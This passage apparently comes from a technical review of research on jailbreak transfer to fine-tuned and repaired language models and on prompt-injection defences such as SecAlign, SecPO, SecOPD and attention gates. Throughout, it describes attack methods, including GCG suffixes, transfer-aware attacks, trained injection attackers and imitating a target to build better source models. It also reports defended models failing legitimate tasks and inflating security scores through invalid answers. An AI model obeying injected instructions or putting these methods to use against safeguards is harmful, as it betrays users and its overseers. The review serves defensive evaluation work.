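GCG exploits shallow alignment. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an original model opens with agreement 2% of the time and gives a harmful answer in 90% of those cases. If a suffix raises the 2% to 60%, the ASR rises from 1.8% to 54%, even though the 90% stays the same. The suffix transfers if it has a similar effect on the opening of the repaired model's answer.

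Early results suggested that attacks transfer easily between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that the original GCG suffixes, built on the open chat models Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. All three targets are now several generations old.

### How to count a transfer

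The transfer success rate (TSR) is the share of all attack prompts that succeed on both the source and the target:

$$\text{TSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\,T_i$$

$S_i$ is 1 if prompt $i$ succeeds on the source and 0 if it fails, and $T_i$ is the same for the target. Suppose an attacker prepares 100 prompts, with these results:

| | Succeeds on target | Fails on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
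| Succeeds on source | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fails on source | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The TSR is 30%. Half of the 60 prompts that succeeded on the source also succeeded on the target, so the transfer rate given source success is 50%. The target's ASR is 35%.

The TSR cannot exceed the ASR on the source, so an attack that works poorly on the source gets a low TSR even if every successful prompt also works on the target. The 50% figure avoids this problem and measures how often prompts that succeed on the source also succeed on the target. The owner of the target should care most about the 35% figure, because the five prompts that failed on the source do as much harm as the others.

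For the same reason, testers should send the target all the prompts, including those that failed on the source. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a related result for suffixes moved between requests instead of between models. GCG suffixes that had scored badly on their own request worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those that had scored well. The suggested explanation is that a heavily optimised suffix fits its own request too closely.

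### Attacks from a model's own ancestor

Tan and colleagues took eight open chat models and fine-tuned each on five harmless datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming and one of school mathematics. They call the eight original models "pretrained", but all had already been through safety training. In the main experiments, the attacker has the original model's weights and never queries the fine-tuned target while preparing the attack. The prompts came from 100 AdvBench requests.

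The ancestors and their descendants complied with at most a few plain requests, so the targets were fine-tuned models with their refusals largely intact, not damaged or repaired models.

GCG prompts transferred best when they were built on the target's own ancestor. In the table, results for descendants are averages over the five fine-tuned versions. The last column gives results for an attack that Tan and colleagues designed to find prompts likely to survive fine-tuning.

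| Ancestor | GCG on the ancestor itself (ASR) | GCG with full access to the descendants | GCG from the ancestor (TSR) | Transfer-aware attack from the ancestor (TSR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 29.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43% | 43.8% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 48.4% | 17.8% | 71.0% |
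| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 59.0% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 65.0% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 72% | 70.2% | 39.6% | 85.6% |

With full access, GCG did about as well against the descendants as against the ancestors, so fine-tuning had not made the models harder to attack. It had, however, disabled many of the old prompts. Judging by the TSR divided by the ancestor's ASR, only 36% to 56% of the prompts that succeeded against the ancestors also worked on the descendants. For Llama 3 8B, almost two-thirds stopped working after fine-tuning on harmless data.

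Ordinary fine-tuning can make most prompts built on the original model stop working, so their failure on a repaired model does not by itself show that the repair added resistance.

The transfer-aware attack succeeded more often than full-access GCG for every ancestor, so GCG's success rate understates what an attacker can achieve. Another full-access attack, AutoDAN, succeeded every time on the DeepSeek descendants, where GCG succeeded 43.8% of the time. The answers were often useful to an attacker. Two people read 50 successful answers from a Llama 2 descendant and judged that 37 contained specific harmful content. The other 13 were vague, incomplete or framed as role-play.

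Tan and colleagues also tested whether the ancestor's activations can be used to predict which prompts will transfer. For Llama 2 7B, a simple classifier applied to activations from the deeper layers predicted this with an accuracy of around 75% or more on descendants not used to train it. Some of what makes a prompt transferable is therefore already present before fine-tuning. Descendants of the same model also share weaknesses. Prompts built on one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B had moderate success on the other four.

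### Targets with more safety training

This study comes closest to testing realignment with models that received RLHF after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The transfer-aware attack still had a TSR of 54% to 76% on these models, depending on the ancestor, compared with 62% to 83% without the RLHF. The extra training lowered the TSR by 5 to 13 points, or about 8 on average.

The researchers also tried several defences. These are the average results for all eight ancestors:

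| Defence | Mean TSR | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 63–89% |
| 1,000 refusals of harmful requests added to the fine-tuning data | 65% | 52–75% |
| 1,000 examples of identifying a request's intent added to the data | 60% | 47–72% |
| Circuit breakers, which disrupt the activations behind harmful answers | 59% | 48–67% |
| PGP-Guard, the study's own defence | 26% | 16–34% |

Neither the RLHF nor the added refusals were a repair, because the models hadn't lost their refusals beforehand, the RLHF used an off-the-shelf reward model, and the refusals were added during the fine-tuning rather than after it. The results are still discouraging for small repairs. A thousand refusals lowered this attack's success by only 11 points, while several methods described earlier use fifty examples or fewer to restore refusals.

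With PGP-Guard, the defender instead secretly reorders and rescales some of the ancestor's weights before fine-tuning, in ways that cancel out. The altered model gives exactly the same answers as the public one, so every prompt that defeats the public model also defeats the altered copy until fine-tuning begins. But fine-tuning starts from different weights and arrives at a different model. The lower TSR therefore shows that prompts built on the public model work less well on the target, not that the target would resist a direct attack. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to the protected weights might be able to work out the secret changes.

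### Thirteen models with little transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, reported a much less alarming result. They built GCG suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco models, each designed to work on 25 AdvBench requests at once, and tried them on 13 open models. They measured how much the suffixes raised ASR compared with the same requests without a suffix, using Llama Guard as the judge.

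Some suffixes worked on other models, but not consistently. The average increase was close to zero on all six models whose developers had used RLHF or DPO for safety (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families). Two other attacks, AutoDAN and BEAST, also transferred poorly to these models.

Using the preference-trained models as sources didn't help much. Suffixes built on either Llama 2 7B or Llama 2 13B failed on the other. Even on the model they were built on, they raised the ASR by only 29 points for the 7B model and 4 points for the 13B model.

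Models that had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning were much easier to attack. A Llama 2 model without earlier alignment, fine-tuned on everyday instructions and a few hundred safety examples, gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of plain requests, averaged over five test sets. Another model, trained to imitate the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat, gave harmful answers to just 0.2%, a lower rate than one of the Starling models. Yet after 100 steps of GCG, the ASR rose by at least 40 points on these fine-tuned models and not at all on Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling.

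These fine-tuned models were not repaired ones, but their training resembles the simplest kind of repair.

Meade and colleagues made only one controlled comparison of DPO and supervised fine-tuning, and it doesn't support choosing DPO for a repair. They trained two copies of a small model with 1.3 billion weights on the same data, one with each method. The DPO copy gave fewer harmful answers to plain requests (2.8% compared with 8.3%), but GCG defeated it just as quickly and about as often. Meade and colleagues suggest that the model or dataset may have been too small for DPO to work well. A repair that uses a few hundred preference pairs could have the same limitation. The robust models had also received far more safety work, in several cases including extensive attacks by human testers, so DPO or RLHF may not be the main reason for their resistance.

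### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the source and target models were related. Llama 2 7B and 13B share a name and a developer, but neither descends from the other. Tan and colleagues attacked direct descendants of the source model. One of their comparisons nearly reproduces the earlier finding. GCG suffixes built jointly on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna had a TSR of 40.2% on descendants of Llama 2 7B, but only 0.6% on descendants of Llama 2 13B and 1.4% on descendants of Llama 3 8B.

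Meade and colleagues found one striking case of transfer among their preference-trained models. Suffixes from one version of Starling raised the attack success rate on the other by 48 points, but suffixes from the second version had no effect on the first.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a general rule. They ran 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests in 20 open models and compared all 380 source–target pairs. To measure how similar two models are, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each one, the 100 others that a model represents most similarly. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their neighbour lists,

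$$m=\frac{|G_1\cap G_2|}{|G_1\cup G_2|},$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of neighbour pairs in the two models. If the models agree on 60 of the 100 neighbours on average, there are 140 different neighbours in total, and $m=60/140\approx 0.43$.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. The prediction was also good for some dissimilar pairs, but it was never poor for highly similar ones. This measures whether the same jailbreaks work best on both models, not how many work. The ranking could be the same on a well-defended target that resists nearly all of them.

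A fine-tuned or repaired model is probably very similar to its ancestor, so this pattern fits the results of Tan and colleagues. One testable implication is that if a repair makes the model's activations more like the original's, prompts that work on the original should become more likely to work on the repaired model.

Prompt injection attacks also tend to transfer better between related models. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), suffixes built on a related model with a similar defence succeeded 63.9% of the time, while those built on Mistral and Qwen never did. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) found that strings that worked on a public model tended to work on its fine-tuned copy.

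The type of attack also matters. A suffix that must work on 25 requests is harder to find than one made for a single request, as in the GCG tests by Tan and colleagues. An attack designed to transfer can work across model families. Tan and colleagues' transfer-aware attack often had a TSR above 60% even when the source was not the target's ancestor. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), a set of six suffixes found on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models reached an ASR of 92.7% on Mistral 7B. That target was already weak, since a simple agreeing phrase reached 51.7%, and the attacker had six suffixes to choose from, the best of which reached 76.0% on its own.

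Attacks also improved between the two studies. Meade and colleagues tested methods from 2023 and early 2024, while the transfer-aware attack dates from the end of 2025. Averaged over the eight ancestors, its TSR was 76%, compared with 22% for GCG. A claim that jailbreaks don't transfer may therefore become outdated even if the models don't change. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their exact rates are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

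### Transfer attacks on repaired models

Few published experiments test attack prompts built on another model against a repaired one. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) includes one such test, which used suffixes built on Vicuna and Llama 2 to attack fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including one repaired with Safe LoRA. Neither source model is an ancestor of Llama 3.1, so the test does not cover an attacker who downloads the original Llama 3.1 and builds the attack on it.

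*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) tested repair methods against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. PAIR works directly on its target, so the PAIR results measure resistance to direct attack, not transfer.

There is also evidence that a small change to a model can block attacks built on the original. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, defend a model with LoRA training that steers an attacker's search towards rare tokens, where the attack either fails or leaves a recognisable trace. They found that suffixes built on the base model failed once a LoRA adapter was in place. But when Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the targets with LoRA on Alpaca, the transfer-aware attack still had a TSR of 66% to 85%. The results may differ because the adapters were trained to do different things, but the attacks also differed.

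Together, these studies give good reason to expect that repaired models keep some of the weaknesses of the models they were derived from. They don't show how often this happens or which repair methods prevent it.

### Which source models to use

A test of a repaired model should use several sources, because each represents an attacker with different knowledge.

| Source | Who could use it | What success on the repaired model suggests |
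|---|---|---|
| Original model | Anyone who knows and can download the ancestor | The repaired model shares weaknesses with the original |
| Damaged model | Someone who has the weights from before the repair | The repair left weaknesses in place |
| Sibling repair | Someone who knows the repair method and applies it to another damaged copy | The method tends to leave or create the same weaknesses |
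| Unrelated model | Someone who doesn't know the ancestor | The weakness is common to many models |

The original model is the most important source of attacks, since an attacker who uses it needs only public information. Comparing it with an unrelated model of similar strength shows how much its relation to the repaired model helps attacks transfer. Suppose prompts built on the original succeed on the repaired model 35% of the time and those built on the unrelated model succeed 10% of the time. If both sets worked equally well on the models they were built on, the 25-point gap is evidence that the original and repaired models share weaknesses.

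Testers also need a control because attack prompts can stop working after even harmless fine-tuning. A copy of the original model that has been fine-tuned on harmless data and still refuses plain requests is a better control than the damaged model, which may comply regardless of the suffix. If 60 of 100 prompts succeed on the original, 30 on the repaired model and 32 on the control, the repaired model is hardly more resistant than the control.

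The damaged model is a realistic source of attacks when an untrusted third party supplied it, because that party still has the weights. But an attack on a model that already complies may stop at a prompt barely stronger than a plain request. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar imbalance, in which suffixes from the more strongly aligned Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did to Llama 3.2. If prompts built on the damaged model fail against the repaired one, the reason may be that the damaged model was too easy to attack.

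Many attackers could make a sibling repair because the methods are public and some, such as the one-example repair in *Safety at One Shot*, cost very little to run. To imitate an outsider, testers should make the sibling with different fine-tuning data and a different random seed. If attack prompts built on the sibling work better than those built on an equally vulnerable original model, the repair method may have introduced a new weakness.

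### Why low transfer doesn't prove robustness

A low transfer rate can mean that the target is robust, the source was a poor choice, or the attack was weak. GCG prompts built on Llama 3 8B had a TSR of only 12.4% against its descendants. The same attack succeeded 34.8% of the time with full access to the descendants, and the transfer-aware attack reached 75.8% without access to them. A tester who ran only the first attack would have badly overestimated the descendants' resistance.

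A prompt that fails on the target model can still help the attacker. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) found that a suffix from one model was an effective starting point for a search on another. An attacker who later gains access to the target, or to a more similar model, can start the search from the failed suffix.

Attackers can also make a better source model themselves. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, adding some of the imitator's own refusals to preserve its safety training. They did this for three pairs of models from different families. When a Qwen model imitated a larger Gemma model, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which corresponds to sharing about 59 of 100 neighbours instead of 44. In all three pairs, jailbreaks built on the imitator then transferred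 better to the model it had imitated.

This attacker can prepare the attack without sending the target a harmful request, so monitoring for such requests wouldn't detect it. Keeping the ancestor secret therefore gives a repaired model only limited protection if outsiders can collect enough of its ordinary answers.

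## Does restoring refusals protect against prompt injection?

Restoring refusals probably does little to protect a model against prompt injection. A model refuses because of what a request asks for, but resisting an injection depends on who is entitled to give the model instructions. The most direct evidence is a model whose safety training greatly improved its refusals but barely changed its score on an injection test. Training aimed at injection works better, although the best-known version fails against attackers who adapt to it.

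### Why there may be nothing to refuse

When an employee types "forward this email to Sam", the email assistant should forward it. If the same words appear in a stranger's email that the employee has asked it to summarise, the assistant should ignore the instruction and write the summary. The words are harmless in both cases, so training a model to recognise harmful requests does not teach it to tell the two cases apart.

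| | The employee asks for it | A stranger's email asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless action | Do it | Ignore it and finish the employee's task |
| Harmful action | Refuse | Ignore it and finish the employee's task |

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests from the user. It may carry over to harmful requests in a document, since a model that won't write malware for the employee may not write it for a stranger either. Even then, a flat refusal leaves the employee without a summary. Refusal training doesn't help when a stranger requests a harmless action.

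In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make the same point about their own model, writing that "even a perfectly safe model could still follow injected adversarial instructions". They use "safety" for avoiding harm in normal operation and "security" for withstanding an adversary. In their main scenario, the attacker emails a user who regularly asks Gemini to summarise unread messages. The email contains injected text meant to make the model forward the user's private emails, which is an ordinary use of an email tool.

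The two skills also call for different attacks. GCG looks for text that makes an agreeable opening more likely. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) points out that an injection usually has to produce a particular tool call with the right details, such as the attacker's address. Making the model more agreeable doesn't necessarily bring it closer to that call. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 23.0% of the time, while AutoInject, the paper's own attack designed for injection, succeeded 42.5% of the time. A repair that restores the opening refusal may therefore leave injections unaffected, because an injection can succeed with a request the model wouldn't have refused anyway.

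### Safety training that barely changed the injection score

K2 is an open model with 65 billion weights from the LLM360 project. In *LLM360 K2*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used 17 tests to compare versions of the model with and without safety fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data contained tens of thousands of harmful requests, versions of such requests disguised using known jailbreaks, and about 34,000 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The table shows the share of safe responses.

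| Test | Without safety tuning | With safety tuning |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 20.50% | 63.50% |
| Jailbreak that forbids the usual wording of refusals | 56.00% | 93.00% |
| "Do anything now" role-play jailbreak | 48.00% | 91.33% |
| Prompt injection | 54.58% | 56.57% |
| Average of all 17 tests | 51.50% | 77.48% |

The average rose by 26 points and the injection score by 2. The injection test has 569 prompts from Tensor Trust, an online game in which some players write instructions to guard a secret and others try to extract it. Two points is about 11 prompts, which could be chance.

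The safety data even included an attack that Liu and colleagues call prompt injection. It starts with a harmless exchange, tells the model to disregard what came before and then asks a harmful question. A model can refuse that question as it would any jailbreak. Learning to refuse such questions doesn't teach it to guard a secret that is sensitive only because of the developer's instructions.

This experiment is limited evidence about realignment because K2 had not lost its refusals beforehand, so it doesn't compare a damaged model with a repaired one. The Tensor Trust attacks are also direct, so the result doesn't show how K2 handles instructions hidden in documents. Still, the safety dataset was far larger than the ten or fifty examples that some repairs use, and it would be surprising if much less data of a similar kind did more for injection resistance.

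### What the injection benchmarks measure

AgentDojo tests agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. It has 97 user tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Combining these with attacker goals, such as sending data to an outside address, gives 949 pairs. The attacker's text is in something the agent reads while working on the user's task. A program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's action and whether it finished the user's task.

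InjecAgent tests a single step. The model receives a user's request, a tool call it has supposedly already made, and the tool's reply, which contains the injection. The attacker aims either to harm the user directly or to steal data. The attack succeeds if the model's next step is to call the attacker's tool.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses two newer benchmarks that are harder in different ways. AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 injected cases. In each task, the agent must change its next action because of what it reads, so it can't ignore everything outside the user's message. DTaP-Bench has 1,998 cases of indirect injection in 12 domains, with fixed but strong attack texts.

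Testers should report three numbers together. One is the ASR, and the other two are utility without an attack and utility under attack, where utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, measured all three for Llama 3.3 70B, with and without two defences that the following sections explain:

| Benchmark | Model | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
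|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Undefended | 53.7% | 36.2% | 23.1% |
| AgentDojo | SecAlign | 67.0% | 63.9% | 2.1% |
| AgentDojo | Attention gates | 58.5% | 52.4% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn | Undefended | 33.7% | 30.9% | 18.5% |
| AgentDyn | SecAlign | 41.7% | 38.3% | 5.4% |
| AgentDyn | Attention gates | 18.3% | 18.4% | 1.4% |

The attention gates have the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on both benchmarks. But they also reduce the number of tasks the model completes on AgentDyn by almost half, and an agent that does less gives an attacker fewer opportunities.

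In the extreme case, an agent does almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues reproduced the setup in which SecAlign's developers had reported an ASR of 0.5% on InjecAgent. In each version of the test, the attack succeeded in at most one of 100 cases, but 90 to 95 of the model's answers were invalid. Most of the invalid answers only repeated the user's earlier tool call. With the model's normal format for tool calls, the ASR was 5%.

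Shi and colleagues warn against mistaking a model's inability to follow instructions for security. They found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. This matters for damaged models because fine-tuning that makes a model worse at using tools could lower its attack success rate and look like improved security.

Utility under attack usually falls when an injection distracts the agent, but AutoInject can train its attacks to let the user's task succeed as well, so high utility doesn't mean the attacks failed. Users also have less reason to suspect an attack when their task succeeds. Under attacks trained this way, GPT-5 nano completed 90.2% of user tasks, compared with 80.4% without an attack, and the ASR was 11.5%.

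### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

A model has to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data before it can treat them differently. StruQ, a defence from 2024, therefore puts the data in a separate type of message. The software marks the start and end of that message with markers that the attacker's text can't remove. StruQ then fine-tunes the model on simulated injections, paired with answers that follow only the trusted request. SecAlign replaces this fine-tuning with preference training, and Meta SecAlign applies an improved version to Llama models, with a dedicated "input" message for data.

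The preference pairs start from an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. Chen and colleagues describe the procedure in *SecPO*:

1. Choose an example that has both an instruction and some data.
2. Insert the instruction from another example at the beginning or end of the data.
3. As the preferred answer $y_w$, use what the undefended model writes when the injection is absent.
4. As the rejected answer $y_l$, use what it writes when the injected instruction is the only request.

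For example, a user asks for a program that finds prime numbers, and the data contain the range and an instruction to give an anagram of "fire". The preferred answer is the program, and the rejected answer is "rife".

In these pairs, the preferred answer responds to the user and the rejected answer responds to an instruction in the data, so DPO rewards the model for distinguishing between the two. Neither answer is harmful or a refusal. In a refusal repair, both answers in a pair respond to the same user, so adding more pairs would not supply the contrast between user and data.

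In *ReasAlign*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason in writing before it answers the user. The model analyses the user's request and points out any conflicting instruction in the data. A second model scores several candidate versions of each reasoning step and keeps the best. On SEP, a benchmark of text tasks with injected instructions, this method had an ASR of 1.1%, compared with 66.9% after training on the same examples without the reasoning. This is good evidence that the reasoning helped. The tests used only fixed attacks, so the result doesn't show how the method fares against an attacker who adapts to it.

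### Fixed attacks and trained attackers

Meta SecAlign does well on static tests and very badly against adaptive attacks. *SecPO* compares an undefended Qwen3.6-27B with a version trained by the Meta SecAlign method and one trained by the study's own method. The table gives the ASRs:

| Attack | Undefended | Meta SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| SEP, genetic search, up to 800 tries | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
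| SEP, TAP, up to 800 tries | 100.0% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| SEP, trained attacker (PISmith), 10 tries | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, genetic search, up to 800 tries | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

When an attack gets several tries, it counts as successful if any of them works. In the genetic search, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising injections. TAP explores a branching tree of rewrites. PISmith uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model, then tests the attacking model on cases outside its training data.

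Meta SecAlign prevented hardly any successful attacks in the AgentDojo search, which succeeded on about 65 of 80 cases against the undefended model and about 63 against the defended one. Testing with only the fixed attack would have shown a 12-fold improvement.

The results in the last column are encouraging but less certain than they look. An ASR of 8.8% means seven successes in 80 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 17%. The people who built the defence also ran the attacks, but the study's lead author, Sizhe Chen, also led the work on Meta SecAlign, which makes the unfavourable results for the older method more credible.

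*Learning to Inject* also found a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on Meta SecAlign, using the 70-billion-weight version and difficult AgentDojo tasks. Five fixed attack templates never succeeded and the sixth had an ASR of 3.12%, while AutoInject reached 21.88%. AutoInject trains a small language model to write a suffix for each case, with at most 260 queries to the target. Since almost all early attempts fail, success alone gives the attacker little to learn from. The reward is therefore

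$$R=\alpha\,r_{\text{attack}}+\beta\,r_{\text{utility}}+\gamma\,r_{\text{compare}},$$

where the first two terms record whether the attack and the user's task succeeded. For the third, another language model estimates whether the new suffix looks more promising than the best one so far. This gives the attacker something to improve even before the first success. The utility term is optional, because a real attacker may have no way to see whether the user's task succeeded.

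These results support Google's decision to test Gemini continuously with adaptive attacks. Shi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well on their fixed test set. A separate study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections reached a similar conclusion.

### Why Meta SecAlign may fail

*SecPO* identifies two possible reasons for the failure. One is that Meta SecAlign learns only from simple, fixed injections. The new method instead attacks the model during training. For each example, an attacking model proposes eight injections and the search keeps the best, repeating this process 30 times. The defended model then trains on the strongest of the 240 attempts. For the Qwen model, Chen and colleagues reused injections from an earlier run on Llama 3.1 8B. Training then took much less computation and still produced the results in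 the table.

The other reason is that DPO limits how far the new model can move from its reference model, which here is the undefended model reading the injected text. That model tends to follow the injection, which is the behaviour the training should remove.

An ideal reference would ignore injections and otherwise behave like the undefended model. No such model exists, but its behaviour on the training examples is easy to calculate, because the researchers added the injections themselves. They can show the undefended model the same input with the injection left out. SecPO keeps the DPO loss and changes only the input to the reference:

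$$g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{injected}})-\log\pi_{\text{undefended}}(y\mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Suppose the undefended model's log-probability for the preferred answer is 40 higher than for the rejected answer on the clean input, but 10 lower with the injection. This shift of 50, multiplied by $\beta=0.1$, makes the quantity inside $\sigma$ 5 lower in the SecPO loss than in the DPO loss. When training has raised the DPO quantity to 3, DPO weights the example by $\sigma(-3)\approx0.05$ and has almost stopped learning from it. The SecPO quantity is still $-2$, so SecPO weights the example by $\sigma(2)\approx0.88$. SecPO therefore keeps learning from the examples where the injection had the strongest effect.

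Across three adaptive attacks, training on stronger injections reduced the attack success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and replacing the DPO loss with the SecPO loss reduced it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation. A model often answers the user and then obeys the injection. In one of their examples, the user asks about biodiversity, and the data contain an instruction to write a sentence about winter. The model trained with Meta SecAlign explains biodiversity correctly and adds the sentence at the end. DPO compares whole answers, so its training signal doesn't identify which part of a mixed answer was wrong.

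SecOPD scores each token separately. The model in training writes an answer to the injected input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores the same tokens as if it had seen only the clean input:

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{original}}(z_t\mid x_{\text{clean}},z_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x_{\text{injected}},z_{<t}).$$

Here $z_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $z_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. If both models give a word about biodiversity a probability of 0.4, its score is 0. If the model in training gives the first word of the winter sentence a probability of 0.5 and the original gives it 0.001, the score is about −6.2, and training makes that word less likely.

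On Qwen3.6-27B, the PISmith attack succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD, 94.0% against Meta SecAlign, and 97.9% against the undefended model. A version trained by reinforcement learning with one reward per answer had an attack success rate of 61.2%. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded at similar rates against SecOPD (4.7%) and Meta SecAlign (5.5%).

The static SEP scores in the two studies are not comparable. For Meta SecAlign on the same Qwen model, *SecOPD* reports an ASR of 28.9% and *SecPO* reports 2.9%. The studies use different judges, and perhaps other settings differ too.

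Peng and colleagues add that their method isn't meant to stop jailbreaks, because it assumes the user is benign. Repairing a model's refusals and training it to resist injections are therefore different problems, and a provider who works on one still needs to test the model on the other.

### Reducing attention to untrusted text

The attention-gate study by Shilov and colleagues, from October 2026, changes how the model reads instead of retraining its existing weights. A language model has many attention heads, each of which decides how much every earlier token influences the next step. A head gives token $j$ a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The defence multiplies each token's contribution by a learned gate between 0 and 1:

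$$\tilde a_j=\frac{\sigma(g_j)\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_k \sigma(g_k)\,e^{s_k}}.$$

The value $g_j$ depends on whether the token belongs to trusted text, untrusted text or the formatting around them. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between the user's request and an injected one. Gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text would change the shares from 50% each to about 91% for the user's request and 9% for the injected one.

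Each head learns its own gates, so some can attend less to untrusted text while others still attend to it. Lowering attention to untrusted text by the same amount in every head works less well. On AgentDojo, GPT-OSS-20B had an ASR of 1.5% and a utility under attack of 50.8% with this uniform reduction, compared with 1.1% and 59.6% with the learned gates. Llama 3.3 70B needs only 46,080 gate values, whereas SecAlign trains 349 million weights.

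To test the defence, Shilov and colleagues used RL-Hammer, which trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. They trained the attacker on 310 InjecAgent cases and tested it on 100 new ones. The table gives the ASR on the new cases, with a column for each model the attacker was trained against. The GPT-OSS-20B results are for its medium reasoning setting.

| Target | Fixed attack | Attacker trained on undefended model | Attacker trained on SecAlign | Attacker trained on gated model |
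|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | 16% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SecAlign | 5% | 3.8% | 81.6% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, gates | 0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, undefended | 0% | 95.0% | 97.2% | 89.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, SecAlign | 0% | 27.2% | 85.2% | 45.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, gates | 0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 2.6% |

All three versions of GPT-OSS-20B withstood every fixed attack in this test, so those attacks didn't reveal how much the versions differed against the best trained attacker, which succeeded 97.2%, 85.2% and 10.0% of the time.

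The result also depends on how well the attacker's training goes. Shilov and colleagues trained two attackers against the SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B. By the end of training, one succeeded on 53.6% of the practice cases and the other on 87.2%. The comparable figure for new cases is the 81.6% in the table. A tester who had trained only the weaker attacker could have concluded that SecAlign was considerably safer.

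The same problem could make the gates look more effective than they are. The attacker trained on the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded only 3.2% of the time even during training, so it had few successes to learn from. It did worse against the gated model than the attacker trained on SecAlign. With a lower reasoning setting in both training and testing, an attacker succeeded 36% of the time against the gated model. Attackers with full access to the weights could reach an ASR of 50%, although they needed about three times as much computing power as for SecAlign. The gates make attacks harder, but a more capable or persistent attacker could still get through.

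### When a model should follow instructions in data

Ignoring every instruction in the data is also a mistake, because some instructions are part of the user's task. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks Meta SecAlign to complete the tasks in an email from Alice. The email contains a request for an outreach message based on a résumé, but Meta SecAlign replies that it can't see any tasks. On CyberSecEval2, a benchmark where many documents contain useful instructions, Meta SecAlign completed 56.4% of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 78.2% for the undefended model and 94.6% for ReasAlign.

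This is the counterpart of over-refusal, and the usual utility tests can miss it. SecAlign left Llama 3.3 70B's scores almost unchanged when Shilov and colleagues asked it exam questions directly. But when they put one worked example before each school mathematics problem, the defended model's accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 93.7% for the undefended model. The defended model often answered the example instead of the question. It had apparently learned from SecAlign training to prefer the first request in its input, which worked on the training data.

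Marking a whole document as untrusted can't solve this problem, since the same document may contain both a legitimate task and an attack. Shi and colleagues argue for several layers of defence, including safeguards in the software around the model. *Learning to Inject* describes one such safeguard, in which the agent fixes its sequence of actions before reading any untrusted data. An injection then can't add a step, but the agent also can't change its plan when the data contains something useful.

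### How injections transfer between models

An attacker who sends one email to many companies may not know which model will read it. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr simulated this by developing AutoInject suffixes on GPT-5 nano and trying them on other models. In one test, they paired a single attacker goal with 16 banking user tasks. In the other, they used eight pairs of user task and attacker goal from all four parts of AgentDojo.

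| Target | ASR, one goal in banking | ASR, eight mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% |

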